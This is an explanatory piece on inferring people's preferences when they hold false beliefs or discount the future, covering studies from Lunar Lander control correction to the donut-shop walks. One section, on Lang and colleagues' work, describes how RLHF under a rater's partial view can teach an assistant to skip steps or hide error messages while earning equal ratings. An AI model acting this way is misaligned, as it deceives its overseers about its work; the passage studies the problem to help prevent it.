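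A program can use the fitted rule in place of the real one in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, and so learn utilities from a player who misunderstands the controls. It can also use the fitted rule to correct the controls. When the player presses a button, the program computes which state he expects to reach and carries out the action whose real effect comes closest. This doesn't require knowing his final goal.

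### Simulated players and real ones

Reddy and colleagues first simulated players who mixed up the four movement buttons on a 7-by-7 grid. The program had 1,000 demonstrations for each training target, and it recovered the players' mistaken beliefs about the buttons more accurately as the number of targets grew. It did better when a player confused the buttons in the same way everywhere than when the confusion varied from square to square. Another simulated player steered a moving point as if it had no inertia, so the point swung back and forth around the target or left the area. The program correctly inferred that this player assumed zero inertia.

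They also used the grid to test inferring unknown utilities. Standard inverse reinforcement learning, which assumed that the player knew what the buttons did, failed to recover the utilities. With the fitted rule, the same method learned them accurately. The researchers also adapted an earlier algorithm by Herman and colleagues to estimate the utilities and the player's rule together. It did better than chance but much worse than first learning the rule on known tasks. All these simulated players chose actions the way the method assumes, so the tests show that the calculation works when its assumptions hold.

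Reddy and colleagues tested people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires a main engine and two side thrusters to land a craft between two flags, placed at one of nine sites. Twelve people played 45 episodes with the normal controls and 45 with the corrected ones, in varying order. With the normal controls, the players often crashed and flew as though they underestimated gravity. The fitted physics ran more slowly than the real game, which is consistent with this pattern because forces are weaker in a slower game.

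With the corrected controls, players landed successfully more often and crashed less often (F(1,11) = 109.58 and 126.33, both p < 0.0001). Each average change was more than ten times its standard error. Players also took 84 actions a minute, up from 18, which helped them keep the craft steady. On a scale from 1 to 7, their agreement that the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25, even though the program now replaced some of their commands.

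This is an early result from a small study, and it is better evidence that the correction helps than that the players held the belief the program inferred. Nobody can check the fitted rule against what a player believed. The craft moved 30% more slowly on average with the corrected controls, and the study did not compare the correction with a program that made the craft calmer for everyone. A player may also know how fast the game is but be unable to plan at that speed. Reddy and colleagues mention the similar possibility that people with perfect knowledge of the physics plan with a simplified version because the real one takes too much thought. Telling a player the true speed would help only if he had it wrong.

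The error that the program found was also one that the players shared. Some players had to start with the corrected controls, so the researchers fitted each player's assistance to recordings of earlier players. A later fit to the player's own recordings gave the same rule. The study didn't test whether the method can distinguish one person's misunderstanding from another's or learn a real person's unknown preferences. The fitted physics had at most seven adjustable numbers, and the method assumed that the player's belief didn't change.

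### Ratings of a misunderstood robot

A person's goals aren't always known. Gong and Zhang (2020), in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?*, try to infer a person's utilities and mistaken beliefs together, from his ratings of what a robot does. They give the example of a robot vacuum cleaner that gets stuck on hardwood floors, so it cleans the rest of the house but stays out of the living room, which has one. An owner who doesn't know about the problem gives the robot a low rating. A program that assumes he does know would infer that he wants the robot to go in and get stuck.

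In their model, the rater imagines how the robot should behave, given what he wants and what he believes it can do, and rates its actual behaviour by how well it matches. The predicted rating is the maximum rating times the geometric mean of the probabilities that his imagined plan gives to the robot's actions. If the maximum is 5 and the plan gives the robot's three actions probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.1, the predicted rating is 5 × 0.081^(1/3), or about 2.2. The program uses all the ratings to approximate the joint posterior over the rater's utilities and beliefs.

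In a simulated grid with one good corner and one bad one, the rater wrongly believed that "up" moved the robot down and "down" moved it up. The distance between the inferred and true utilities was 12.17 for the full method. When the same method assumed that the rater understood the robot, the distance was 26.72, and it learned roughly the opposite of what the rater wanted.

Their study with people used animated robots that fetch coffee, sometimes in the rain. A robot can stay dry under an umbrella but may then spill the coffee. One group rated a humanoid robot and another rated a non-humanoid mobile robot. Each group had 20 participants, of whom 12 were usable. The researchers had decided that the humanoid would spill less, but before seeing the robots at work, participants rated it as more likely to spill, with an average of 3.58 out of 5 against 2.92 for the other robot (p = 0.047). They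 also cared more about the humanoid getting wet (3.67 against 2.83, p = 0.027).

Using the later ratings of seven demonstrations, the full method inferred both differences in the right direction. The version that left out beliefs inferred that people cared more about the other robot getting wet. Unlike in the food-truck experiments, the researchers could check these inferences against what participants had said they wanted. But the check was only two comparisons between small groups, and a method could get the direction of either right by luck. Gong and Zhang acknowledge that different pairs of utilities and beliefs can explain the same ratings, so the result depends partly on the priors.

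### People who are still learning

Both methods treat the person's belief as fixed. But someone new to a film service may try several genres before finding out that he likes thrillers, so his early choices are poor evidence of his taste. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, ask what an observer can infer about such a person's preferences from seeing his choices but not how much he enjoyed them. The answer depends on how the person learns, and they study two models of learning.

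A **no-regret learner** eventually does almost as well as if he had known the best option from the start. His regret after T films is the enjoyment he would have had from always choosing the best genre, minus the enjoyment he actually had. The model requires only that regret grow more slowly than T, so his average regret per film falls towards zero.

An observer can find out which action this learner prefers in each state. In the film example, the observer only needs to guess each time that the learner's favourite genre is the one he chose last. If utilities lie between 0 and 1, the total loss from acting on these guesses is at most the learner's own regret plus 1.

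But Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that no method is guaranteed to recover the rest of his preferences. Someone who picks a thriller every time has no regret, whether he enjoys only thrillers or enjoys every genre equally. His choices are the same in both cases, so watching him for longer doesn't help.

The other model is a **softmax learner**, who chooses by softmax from his current estimates of the utilities, while those estimates approach the truth. An observer can recover all the utilities from his choices, up to a constant added to all of them. Suppose that over a long record he picks thrillers 60% of the time, comedies 30% and documentaries 10%. With α = 1, the difference in utility between two genres is the logarithm of the ratio of their shares, so thrillers are worth 0.69 more to him than comedies, and comedies 1.10 more than documentaries. His early choices distort the shares,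 but they count for less as the record grows. If his total error grows as √T, the observer's average error falls roughly as 1/√T.

This guarantee applies only once he has tried every option, and it is weak for options he rarely picks. The observer must also know α, because the same shares with α = 0.5 would imply differences twice as large. When actions have later consequences, the method recovers the expected utility of each action in each state, rather than the utility of each step. The researchers leave as a conjecture whether some method can also match the learner's choice probabilities with a similar guarantee.

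A person who finds the best option at once and stays with it gives an observer the least information about his other preferences. If someone occasionally chooses worse options, and these lapses follow softmax, the observer can infer how much worse he thinks those options are.

These are proofs about idealised learners, with no experiments on people. Abdel Sadek and colleagues note that the softmax learner must eventually estimate the utilities perfectly, which people with limited reasoning may never do. The Lunar Lander players, for example, tended to disagree that they had improved over time with the normal controls (average rating 3.08 out of 7).

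### Raters who see only part of the work

Gong and Zhang's participants could watch everything the robot did, but people who rate AI systems often can't see everything the system does. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train language models, people compare pairs of outputs and a program infers a utility function from their choices. The system then learns to produce outputs with high inferred utility. The standard inference method assumes that raters have seen everything that happened and that their choices follow a softmax rule.

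*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) replaces this with a rater who forms a belief about what happened and compares expected utilities under that belief. In one example, an AI assistant installs the programming language Python and then NumPy, a package for numerical work. The rater sees only a log. By default, a successful NumPy installation leaves no message, so the log looks the same as if the assistant had skipped that step. The assistant can also produce a detailed log, which the rater would rather not read.

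Suppose Python is worth 1 to the rater, NumPy is worth another 5, and a detailed log subtracts 1 from that value. When he sees the short log, he thinks there is only a 0.1 probability that the assistant installed NumPy, so he values the short log at 0.1 × 6 + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5.

| What the assistant did | True utility | What the log shows | Value to the rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installed Python, skipped NumPy | 1 | Python only | 1.5 |
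| Installed both, default log | 6 | Python only | 1.5 |
| Installed both, detailed log | 5 | Both, at length | 5 |

The rater prefers the detailed log by 3.5. A program that assumes he saw everything infers that he likes detailed logs, and the assistant learns to produce them. A trusting rater, who gives a probability of 0.9 that NumPy is installed, values the short log at 5.5. The assistant then does best by skipping NumPy, because that earns the same rating with no risk of a visible failure.

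If the program has the sceptical rater's probability, 0.1, it can work backwards from the 1.5, but it also needs the value of Python alone. It can get this from other comparisons. A failed NumPy installation does appear in the log, so the rater can compare a failure after installing Python with a failure without it, and the difference is the value of Python, 1. The program can then solve 0.1 × U + 0.9 × 1 = 1.5 for U, the value of the quiet installation. The result is 6, which is more than the value of the detailed one.

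Lang and colleagues prove that, with unlimited comparisons and a known belief, this correction works if and only if no other possible utility function would give the rater the same expected values for everything he can observe. The ratings then determine the total utility of every course of events, up to an added constant. The NumPy example meets this condition.

In another example, even a perfect model of the rater's beliefs isn't enough to infer his utilities. An assistant can install a package with or without a command that hides error messages, and a successful installation produces the same log either way. A program can learn from the ratings only the average utility of the two kinds of success, weighted by how likely the rater thinks each one is. A program that models his beliefs perfectly could therefore still infer a very high utility for successes with hidden errors, and so encourage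 the assistant to hide them.

In four small simulated tests, standard training never found the best behaviour, while training that modelled the rater's belief found it in three. The condition didn't hold in one of those three, and Lang and colleagues attributed that success to luck.

They also prove that, when the condition holds, small enough errors in the assumed belief cause only small errors in the inferred utilities. How small they must be depends on the case. If the program assumes the sceptical rater's probability is 0.15 instead of 0.1, it infers that the quiet installation is worth 4.3 and again wrongly prefers the detailed log.

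People are also unlikely to hold a probability for every sequence of events that could have produced a log. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, instead describe a belief by how strongly the rater thinks certain features are present. They cite an early experiment in which a simulated robot hand was supposed to grasp a ball. Some raters watching the video thought it had done so when the hand was only in front of the ball. A program with an accurate model of what they believed can attribute their approval to grasping and train the robot to grasp.

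In this version, the correction works if the rater's beliefs vary enough across what he sees to separate every possible combination of features. If he believed in every clip that the hand was exactly as gentle as it was successful, his ratings couldn't show which of the two he valued. The program doesn't need his exact beliefs if its model can represent every utility function and set of ratings compatible with them, and still meets the same condition on beliefs. Lang and Forré suggest building such models from the internal representations of large AI models, but haven't tested this.

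## How a time-inconsistent person plans: the walk past the donut shop

A person can know all the relevant facts and still abandon a plan he made that morning. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* (Evans, Stuhlmüller, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017), an online book about writing models of people as short programs, discusses a smoker who wants to quit and knows the risks. It argues that a brief belief that smoking is good for him wouldn't explain a lapse, because he would have to observe something new to change his belief, and a craving changes what he wants without giving him new information. A model of him therefore needs preferences that depend on how close the cigarette is.

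### How a preference reverses

Suppose someone would rather have $100 now than $110 tomorrow, but would rather have $110 in 31 days than $100 in 30 days. Both choices offer him $10 for waiting one more day. If his attitude to delay stays the same, he will abandon his plan to wait when day 30 comes and take the $100.

Hyperbolic discounting predicts this pattern. It multiplies the value of an outcome at delay d by 1/(1 + kd), where a larger k means more impatience. With k = 1 and d in days, $110 tomorrow is worth $55 today, so he takes the $100. A month ahead, the $100 is worth 100/31, or $3.23, and the $110 is worth 110/32, or $3.44, so he plans to wait. The two options are worth the same to him when the $100 is nine days away, since 100/10 equals 110/11, and after that he prefers the $100. Any k above 0.1 produces such a reversal, while a person with a lower k always waits for the $110.

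The reversal happens because one more day of delay matters less when the outcome is already far off. Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) point out in *Decoupling Time and Risk* that with k = 1, the first day of delay halves an outcome's value, while the tenth removes only 1/11 of the value left after nine days.

Under exponential discounting, a reward d days away has weight δ^d, so each extra day of delay multiplies its value by δ. Someone who prefers $100 now to $110 tomorrow must have a δ below 10/11, so he will also prefer $100 in 30 days to $110 in 31. No value of δ can make him choose the $100 in the first case and the $110 in the second.

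Economists often use a simpler alternative, quasi-hyperbolic or β–δ discounting. An outcome now has weight 1, and an outcome at any later delay d has weight β × δ^d, with β below 1. Laibson (2018) illustrates it with β = 1/2 and δ = 1, which halves the value of everything that isn't immediate. The choice today is then between values of $100 and $55, and the choice a month ahead is between values of $50 and $55. This person switches to the $100 only when he can have it at once, whereas the hyperbolic discounter with k = 1 switches nine days earlier. Economists call the extra weight on the present "present bias", and a later section covers how strong it is in real decisions.

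The hyperbolic curve comes from psychology. Laibson (1996), in *Hyperbolic Discount Functions, Undersaving, and Savings Policy*, credits George Ainslie with the evidence that animals and people discount in roughly this way. Laibson worked out what this would mean for saving. In *Golden Eggs and Hyperbolic Discounting* (1997), he studied a consumer who can put money into an asset that takes one period to sell. The delay helps the consumer by stopping him from spending the money on impulse.

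A curve fitted to someone's choices about money may reflect both his impatience and how hard he finds it to value a delayed payment. Enke, Graeber and Oprea (2024), in *Complexity and Time*, found nearly the same hyperbolic pattern in tasks that required similar calculations but involved no delay. The pattern was stronger in people who chose inconsistently or were unsure of their answers. The curve may therefore be a poor guide to how someone behaves near a donut.

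### Why a constant rate keeps plans stable

In *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956), the economist Robert Strotz asked when a person who is free to reconsider his plan will keep to it, assuming he learns nothing new and his circumstances turn out as he expected. Strotz proved that when the weight a person gives an outcome depends on how far in the future it is, his plans are consistent in general only if he discounts exponentially.

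As time passes, future outcomes get closer and their weights change. If all the weights change by the same factor, their ratios stay the same, so the person's ranking of plans does too. This requires each extra day of delay to change an outcome's weight by the same factor, however distant the outcome is, and only exponential weights, δ^d, meet that condition. With hyperbolic weights, the nearer of two outcomes grows in weight by a larger factor as both approach, so the person may come to prefer it even if they preferred the other at first.

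The result applies only to weights that depend on how far away a date is. In Strotz's example, he gives extra weight to champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That extra weight stays the same as the day approaches, so it causes no inconsistency. Hyperbolic discounting likewise makes a person inconsistent only if he measures delays from the present each time he chooses. If he instead set the weights once, on the day he made his plan, and kept them, then on day 30 he would still compare $3.23 with $3.44 and wait for the larger sum. Moghimi and colleagues build reinforcement-learning programs that work this way, which have to keep track of how much time has passed as well as their current state.

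Strotz also described how people might respond to their own inconsistency. Someone who doesn't notice it keeps making plans and abandoning them. A person who notices it can try to bind himself in advance, as Strotz did by taking his salary in twelve monthly payments instead of nine, although this cost him interest. If a person can't bind himself, he can look for the best plan among those he will follow.

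In 1999, O'Donoghue and Rabin defined separate types of person based on this difference in self-knowledge. *Naive QH Discounting* (2024), a set of university lecture slides, gives their definitions in terms of β. A time-consistent person has β = 1. A sophisticated person has β below 1 and knows that she will have the same bias in every later period. A naive person has the same bias but wrongly expects to keep to her present plan. The slides also cover partial naivety, in which a person foresees only part of her bias.

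### One change separates the two types

The expected utility in the first section assumed that people predict their own later actions correctly. Evans and colleagues drop this assumption by adding the delay d, the number of steps between the present and the action the person is thinking about:

EU(s, a, d) = U(s, a) / (1 + kd) + average of EU(s′, a′, d + 1)

P(a | s, d) ∝ exp(α × EU(s, a, d))

When the person actually acts, d is 0. When she considers what will happen one step later, d is 1, and so on. To compute the average, she also has to predict her next action, a′. The two types differ only in how they make this prediction:

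- The naive person draws a′ from the choice rule at delay d + 1. She imagines that her later self will discount everything from today, as she does now.
- The sophisticated person draws a′ from the choice rule at delay 0. She knows that when the time comes, her later self will treat that moment as the present.

Both types still use d + 1 when they value the result of that action, so the sophisticated person is as impatient as the naive one and will feel the same temptation at the same place. She differs only in predicting it better. The naive person expects her later self to behave like someone who set the weights at the start and kept them.

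Under β–δ discounting, a naive person imagines that her later self will be fully time-consistent, because β applies equally to every outcome after today and so doesn't affect how she compares them. The model of Evans and colleagues allows for non-discounting, naive and sophisticated people, but not partially naive ones.

### Alice and Beth go to lunch

Evans and colleagues illustrate the two types with a walk to lunch. Alice, who is naive, takes the shortest route to a vegetarian cafe. The route passes a donut shop, and she goes in. Beth has similar preferences but is sophisticated, so she takes a longer route that avoids the donut shop.

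The numbers in this example are illustrative. Donuts give 10 on arrival and −10 one step later, when the person regrets them. The cafe gives −10 on arrival, because the meal is less enjoyable, and 20 one step later. Without discounting, the donuts total 0 and the cafe totals 10. Walking gives 0, k is 1, and for now each person always takes the option that seems best.

At the start, the donut shop is 3 steps away and the cafe is 5:

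Donuts: 10/4 − 10/5 = 0.50

Cafe: −10/6 + 20/7 = 1.19

Alice therefore sets off for the cafe. The table shows how she values the two meals as she walks.

| Steps taken | Donuts | Cafe |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1.19 |
| 1 | 0.83 | 1.33 |
| 2 | 1.67 | 1.50 |
| 3, at the donut shop's door | 5.00 | 1.67 |

Both meals gain value as she approaches, but the donuts gain much more because their pleasure comes before the regret. One step before the door, she already prefers the donuts. At the door, the pleasure of 10 counts in full and the regret counts half, so the donuts are worth 5.00 and she goes in.

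Beth would value the meals the same way at each of these points. But at the start she predicts that she would choose the donuts at the door, so she expects the short route to end in donuts, worth 0.50. The longer route takes 7 steps and passes no donut shop. The cafe is worth −10/8 + 20/9 = 0.97 by this route, so she takes it. The cafe would be worth 1.19 by the short route, which is two steps shorter, but she wouldn't carry out that plan.

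The example assumes that anyone who reaches the cafe eats there. If Beth could reconsider at the door, the meal would be worth −10 + 20/2 = 0 to her, while donuts two steps away would be worth 0.83, so she would leave to get them. A sophisticated person would foresee this, so the long route helps only if it removes the temptation for long enough.

With exponential discounting and δ = 0.9, the cafe is worth 6.48 times as much as the donuts, both at the start and at the donut shop's door. This person takes the short route and walks past the shop. Someone with δ = 0.5 is equally consistent, but he values the cafe at 0 and the donuts above 0 from both places, so he sets out for donuts and never changes his mind. Strotz's condition therefore ensures that a person follows his plan, but the plan may still be bad for him. *A New Argument for EDU*, a philosophy paper on exponential discounting, recounts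 that Paul Samuelson proposed a constant rate for simplicity and rejected any ethical reading of it. Within a few decades, economists came to treat a constant rate as the only rational way to discount, partly because of Strotz's proof.

### When there is no way round

If every route to the cafe passes the donut shop, Beth expects to end up with donuts even if she sets out for the cafe. Evans and colleagues include a second donut shop, slightly closer to the start. Suppose it is 2 steps away in another direction. At the start, Beth values donuts there at 10/3 − 10/4 = 0.83, compared with 0.50 at the shop on the way to the cafe, so she goes straight to the nearer shop. Alice also ends up with donuts, but at the shop further away.

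Beth may instead value the cafe enough to resist the donuts. At the donut shop's door, she prefers the cafe only if its later benefit is above 33.3 instead of 20. If it is, she correctly predicts that she will walk past, and both she and Alice take the short route and eat at the cafe.

A sophisticated person may also choose donuts even when a longer route would avoid the temptation. If the cafe's later benefit is 18, the long route is worth 0.75 to Beth and the nearer donut shop is worth 0.83, so she goes straight to the donut shop. Without discounting, the cafe would be worth 8 and the donuts 0. Alice would still set out for the cafe and give in to the donuts on the way.

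Softmax choice makes these predictions less certain. Suppose α is 5, the later benefit is again 20, and the only decisions are which route to take and whether to enter the donut shop. At the start, Alice thinks there is a 3% chance that she will go in, and she takes the short route with probability 0.73. Once at the door, she is almost certain to go in. Beth correctly predicts that she would do the same, so she takes the short route with probability 0.09.

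With α = 1, Alice would give herself a one-in-three chance of entering the shop. The short route would then be worth 0.96 to her, slightly less than the long one. She expects to choose more randomly at the door than she really will, because softmax works on discounted utilities and discounting shrinks the differences between distant meals. α and k therefore have to be considered together.

### Waiting for the deadline

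The same recursion describes procrastination. In the online book's example, a naive person puts off a task every day until the deadline, although someone with the same preferences who didn't discount would do it immediately.

Suppose the task is due in ten days. Doing it costs 10 on the day and brings 25 the day after, and each day of waiting costs 0.1. With k = 1, a person who hasn't started values the possible plans as follows:

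| When the work gets done | Value today |
|---|---|
| Today | 2.50 |
| Tomorrow | 3.23 |
| In 2 days | 2.77 |
| In 3 days | 2.32 |

The best plan is always to work tomorrow. The naive person believes he will, so he waits, then makes the same calculation the next morning. He works on day 10, when the only alternative is never doing the task.

A sophisticated person reasons backwards from the deadline. She knows that she would work on day 10 if the task were still undone. On day 9 or day 8, she would rather wait until day 10 than work at once. On day 7, waiting until day 10 would be worth 2.32 and working at once 2.50, so she would work. By the same reasoning, she would also work on day 4 and on day 1, so she does the task on day 1. If she had eleven days, she would do it on day 2.

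### When a shop may be closed

So far, Alice and Beth have known which shops are open. Evans and colleagues add the uncertainty of the food-truck model by replacing the state s with a belief that the person updates as the hungry student did. To compute expected utility, she now also averages over the states she thinks possible and over what she may observe next. The naive person still predicts her next action at delay d + 1 and the sophisticated person at delay 0, but both now account for what they may have learned by then.

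For example, suppose Beth thinks the donut shop on the short route is open with probability q, and she can find out only when she reaches it. If it is open, she will give in, and if it is closed, she will continue to the cafe. At the start, the short route is worth

q × 0.50 + (1 − q) × 1.19

The short route is worth more than the long route's 0.97 if q is below 0.32. If she puts q at 0.2, the short route is worth 1.05, so she takes it. If the shop turns out to be open, she goes in and ends up taking the same walk as Alice, even though she predicted her own behaviour correctly and was wrong only about the shop.

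### The person as a short program

Evans and colleagues write this model in WebPPL as a probabilistic program, which is a program that can make random choices. WebPPL can compute the probability of each possible result. It can also work backward from an observed action to the utilities and biases that make that action likely.

The version of the program without uncertainty is about twenty lines long and has two functions. The first gives each action a probability by applying softmax to the actions' expected utilities. The second computes an action's expected utility by discounting its immediate utility, simulating the next state, and calling the first function to predict the next action. The functions call each other, just as the two equations refer to each other. To make the naive person sophisticated, a programmer only has to replace "delay + 1" with 0 in the line that predicts the next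 action.

Other biases can be added in the same way. Changing the line that computes the hyperbolic weight can give β–δ discounting instead. The online book adds a limit on how many steps ahead the person looks, which becomes another unknown number alongside k, α and whether the person is naive or sophisticated. The inference procedure doesn't need to be redesigned for each new assumption because it works on whatever program describes the person.

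The program that simulates Alice is easy to write but can be slow to run, because her imagined choice at a given square depends on how far in the future she expects to be there. The computer may have to work out her choice at the same square for many different delays and, when she is uncertain, for many possible beliefs at each delay. Evans and colleagues used small grids and a limited set of values for each unknown, so the computer could check every combination.

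## What three walks to lunch reveal: inferring preference, belief and temptation together

An observer who sees Alice go into the donut shop doesn't know that she is naive, how impatient she is or how much she likes either meal. Evans and colleagues infer all of this at once by running the model from the previous section backwards. They treat five things about a person as unknown:

- the utility of each restaurant, both on arrival and one step later
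- what she believed at the start about which places were open
- her type, which can be non-discounting, naive or sophisticated
- her discount rate k
- her noise parameter α

Bayes' rule then gives a joint posterior, as in the food-truck model. *Modeling Agents with Probabilistic Programs* explains that the observer doesn't need to track the delay d, because delays matter only in the plans the person imagines.

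The priors are independent and uniform, so every value of k within a bounded interval is equally likely, whatever the utilities are. The program checks every combination on its grid, so the posterior is exact for the values included. Reusing intermediate results saves time, but the number of combinations still grows quickly. Ten values for each of seven unknown numbers would give ten million combinations.

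Evans developed earlier models of false beliefs and time inconsistency in his doctoral thesis, *Bayesian computational models for inferring preferences* (2015), where he also modeled each person as a short program. The 2016 conference paper applies this approach to three examples.

### The walk that ends at the donut shop

In the first example, Alice ends her walk at the donut shop on the way to the cafe instead of the nearer donut shop. The observer knows that she has accurate beliefs about the restaurants and that the two donut shops are identical.

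This walk is hard to explain if her preferences are stable. If she wanted donuts, she could have gone to the nearer shop, and if she wanted the cafe, she would have walked past the donut shop. A model without time inconsistency can only explain the walk as a mistake. Suppose each step lowers her utility by 1 and the second shop is one step further than the first. With α = 5, someone who wants donuts is about 150 times as likely to choose the nearer shop as the further one. With α = 0.5, she is only 1.6 times as likely to, which makes the walk unsurprising but also makes almost any other behavior unsurprising.

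The program finds two explanations, that Alice's choices are very noisy or that she is naive. If she is naive, she must value the cafe more than the donuts, because otherwise she wouldn't have set out for it. But she can't value it so much more that she would have resisted the donuts at the shop door.

We can see how this limits the utilities by reusing the previous section's illustrative numbers but treating the cafe's later benefit as unknown. The donuts total 0, and the cafe's total is its later benefit minus 10. With k = 1, she sets out for the cafe only if the later benefit is above 17.5, since otherwise the nearer donut shop looks better from the start. As before, she gives in at the second donut shop only if the later benefit is below 33.3. The table repeats the calculation for other discount rates.

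| Discount rate k | Later benefit that explains the walk | Cafe's total advantage over donuts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 11.7 to 12.0 | 1.7 to 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.4 to 20.8 | 5.4 to 10.8 |
| 1 | 17.5 to 33.3 | 7.5 to 23.3 |
| 4 | 20.5 to 118.4 | 10.5 to 108.4 |

Under the naive explanation, she prefers the cafe to the donuts in every row, but how strongly depends heavily on k. A nearly patient person gives in only if the two meals are almost equally good, while a very impatient one may give in even if the cafe is far better. With uniform priors, the walk also makes a high k more likely, because a high k is compatible with more utilities.

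### The detour past the noodle shop

In the second example, Beth takes the long way round to the cafe. If she is sophisticated and knows what is open, this route restricts her utilities in much the same way. With k = 1, the cafe's later benefit must be between 18.8 and 33.3. Below that range, she would go straight to the nearer donut shop, and above it, she could take the short route and trust herself to walk past the other donut shop.

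But the long route also leads past a closed noodle shop, and the observer doesn't know whether she knew it was closed. She may have set out for noodles, found the shop closed and settled for the cafe. In that case, the detour isn't evidence of temptation, and she may not discount at all.

As with the hungry student, the program must infer belief and desire together. If Beth was confident that the noodle shop was open, the walk is most likely when she likes noodles very much. If she thought it was closed, her taste for noodles didn't affect her route, so the observer learns nothing about it. High noise is a third possibility.

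Another day's walk could help distinguish the two explanations. Suppose Beth has now seen that the noodle shop has closed for good. She has no reason to go that way again if she was looking for noodles, but she has the same reason as before if she was avoiding donuts. Say the probability of a second detour is 0.1 if she was looking for noodles and 0.9 if she was avoiding donuts. If the two explanations were equally likely after one walk, a second detour makes avoidance nine times as likely as the search for noodles. It still wouldn't rule out that she enjoys the longer walk.

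In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate (2024) point out that Evans and colleagues did not formally characterise how far behaviour can determine the utilities in such models. A later section covers Skalse and Abate's proofs.

### Donuts twice, the cafe once

In the third example, the same person has lunch three times. She eats at a donut chain twice and at the cafe once, and on the day she eats at the cafe, she takes Beth's long detour.

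A model without time inconsistency infers that she prefers donuts. With the numbers used for the smoker (a preference of 1 in either direction and α = 1), two donut lunches and one cafe lunch give a probability of 0.73 that donuts are better for her. This model can only explain the detour as noise, so its predictions of her later lunches are very uncertain.

A sophisticated person could make all three choices with the same preferences. She avoids the donut shop when she can take a route around it and gives in when she can't. When Evans and colleagues included this possibility, the posterior probability that she prefers the cafe was 0.59 (95% interval ±0.05).

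The model therefore reverses the conclusion that comes from counting lunches, but it still gives a probability of about 0.4 that she prefers donuts. Its answer also depends on the prior for noise. If people whose choices are very noisy are common, the detour may well be a slip by someone who prefers donuts. As the researchers lowered the prior probability of high noise, the probability that she prefers the cafe rose above 0.59.

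### The friend who promises to help

Evans and colleagues' slides for a talk on the paper include another case, from their 2015 workshop paper *Learning the Preferences of Bounded Agents*. A friend will submit a paper in eight days and would like comments on it. You can promise to help, and then decide each day whether to do the work. Doing it lowers your utility by 1 and brings a benefit R on every day that remains. Each day the promise goes unkept lowers your utility by a tiny amount. The program receives a record of someone who promises at once and then never does the work.

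A consistent person would not make a promise he will never keep, since it only leaves him worse off. The model without discounting therefore infers high noise. It also infers a low R, because helping promptly would bring R on six days, and a consistent person would do the work if R were above about 0.17.

A naive person may care much more than that. If k = 1 and we ignore the tiny daily cost, he promises at once and then keeps putting the work off whenever R is between 0.5 and 1. Like the procrastinator in the previous section, he always expects to work tomorrow. The work costs him 1 today but seems to cost only 0.5 tomorrow, and the 0.5 he expects to save by waiting is more than the R/2 that the extra day's benefit is worth to him. With R = 0.9, he never helps, even though helping promptly would be worth 4.4 in total.

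When the researchers allowed for both consistent and naive people, the estimate of R was higher than under the consistent model, though still low. The estimate is a compromise because his behavior could mean either that he doesn't care about his friend or that he cares and discounts steeply. Kumar (2016), in *AI Researcher Owain Evans*, a project summary from the Future of Life Institute, which funded the work, reports that assuming an optimal agent in scenarios like these can lead to arbitrarily large mistakes.

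### Asking people about the same walks

Like the hungry student, Alice has no real preferences to check these answers against. Evans and colleagues instead asked people to interpret the same walks.

In the first experiment, 120 people saw either Alice's walk or Beth's. The researchers told them that the walker knew all the relevant facts and showed them two earlier episodes in which she had gone efficiently to the cafe. Participants then rated four explanations from 1 to 3. For Alice's walk, the explanations were that donuts had tempted her, she wanted variety, she preferred donuts, or the cafe was too far away. For Beth's, they were that she was avoiding temptation, wanted variety, liked the longer walk, or wanted to try the noodle shop.

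On average, participants rated giving in to temptation highest as an explanation for Alice's choice, and avoiding temptation highest for Beth's. In the food-truck model, observers explain behaviour by looking for beliefs and desires that make it reasonable, but these participants readily accepted that Alice had acted against her own preference.

They also had a lot of help. The earlier episodes had already suggested that she preferred the cafe, and the instructions ruled out ignorance. The researchers also supplied the explanations, although they chose them from the ones people had written most often in a pilot study.

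In the second experiment, participants saw only a single walk. They learned nothing about earlier lunches and weren't told whether the person knew what was open. In Beth's walk, the noodle shop was closed. This time participants wrote their own explanations, 31 people for Alice's walk and 40 for Beth's, and the researchers sorted the answers into temptation, false belief, preference and "other".

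Some participants mentioned temptation. One wrote that the man had headed for the cafe but couldn't resist the donut shop on his way. But false beliefs and ordinary preferences were more common explanations. One participant suggested that he hadn't known about the nearer donut shop, and another that he might like the second shop's donuts better. One thought he took the detour because he had been heading for the noodle shop and found it closed.

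The model also scored false beliefs and preferences above temptation. Evans and colleagues report that the model and the participants agreed on the three highest-scoring explanations for both walks, but this agreement is modest because the only remaining category was "other". The groups were also small. If a third of 31 people give an explanation, the 95% interval for its true share is about 17% to 50%, so the experiment can't establish the order of explanations with similar shares.

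### Why a false belief outscored temptation

The model scores each explanation by the average probability that people who fit it would take the observed walk. It averages over everything else that is unknown about these people, then scales the scores to sum to 1. Temptation scores low because a tempted person takes the observed walk only if her utilities fall within a narrow range.

For example, suppose the cafe's total advantage over donuts could be anything from −30 to 30, with all values equally likely. A naive person with k = 1 takes Alice's walk if the advantage is between 7.5 and 23.3, which is 26% of the range. A person with stable preferences who doesn't know about the nearer donut shop takes it whenever she prefers donuts, which is half the range. The walk is therefore about twice as likely under the false belief as under temptation. If k is 0.5, temptation produces the walk over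 only 9% of the range.

Most tempted people would not have taken this walk. Those who cared less about the cafe would have gone to the nearer donut shop, and those who cared more would have resisted. Temptation explains the walk perfectly, but only when the values are carefully matched, so it is less probable than an explanation that works for many values.

This comparison changes if earlier lunches have already established that she values the cafe more, because only advantages between 0 and 30 then remain. Temptation fits 53% of that range. Ignorance of the nearer donut shop fits none of it, because someone with stable preferences who likes the cafe better would have walked on to the cafe. This explains how temptation could come out ahead in the first experiment and behind in the second without the two results conflicting. With a new user, temptation should likewise look unlikely until a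 program has data on what the user chooses when no temptation is near.

The comparison also depends on the limits chosen for the prior. If the cafe's advantage could lie anywhere between −60 and 60, temptation with k = 1 would fit only 13% of the range, while the false belief would still fit half. Widening the interval this way doubles the odds against temptation, even though the prior is still uniform.

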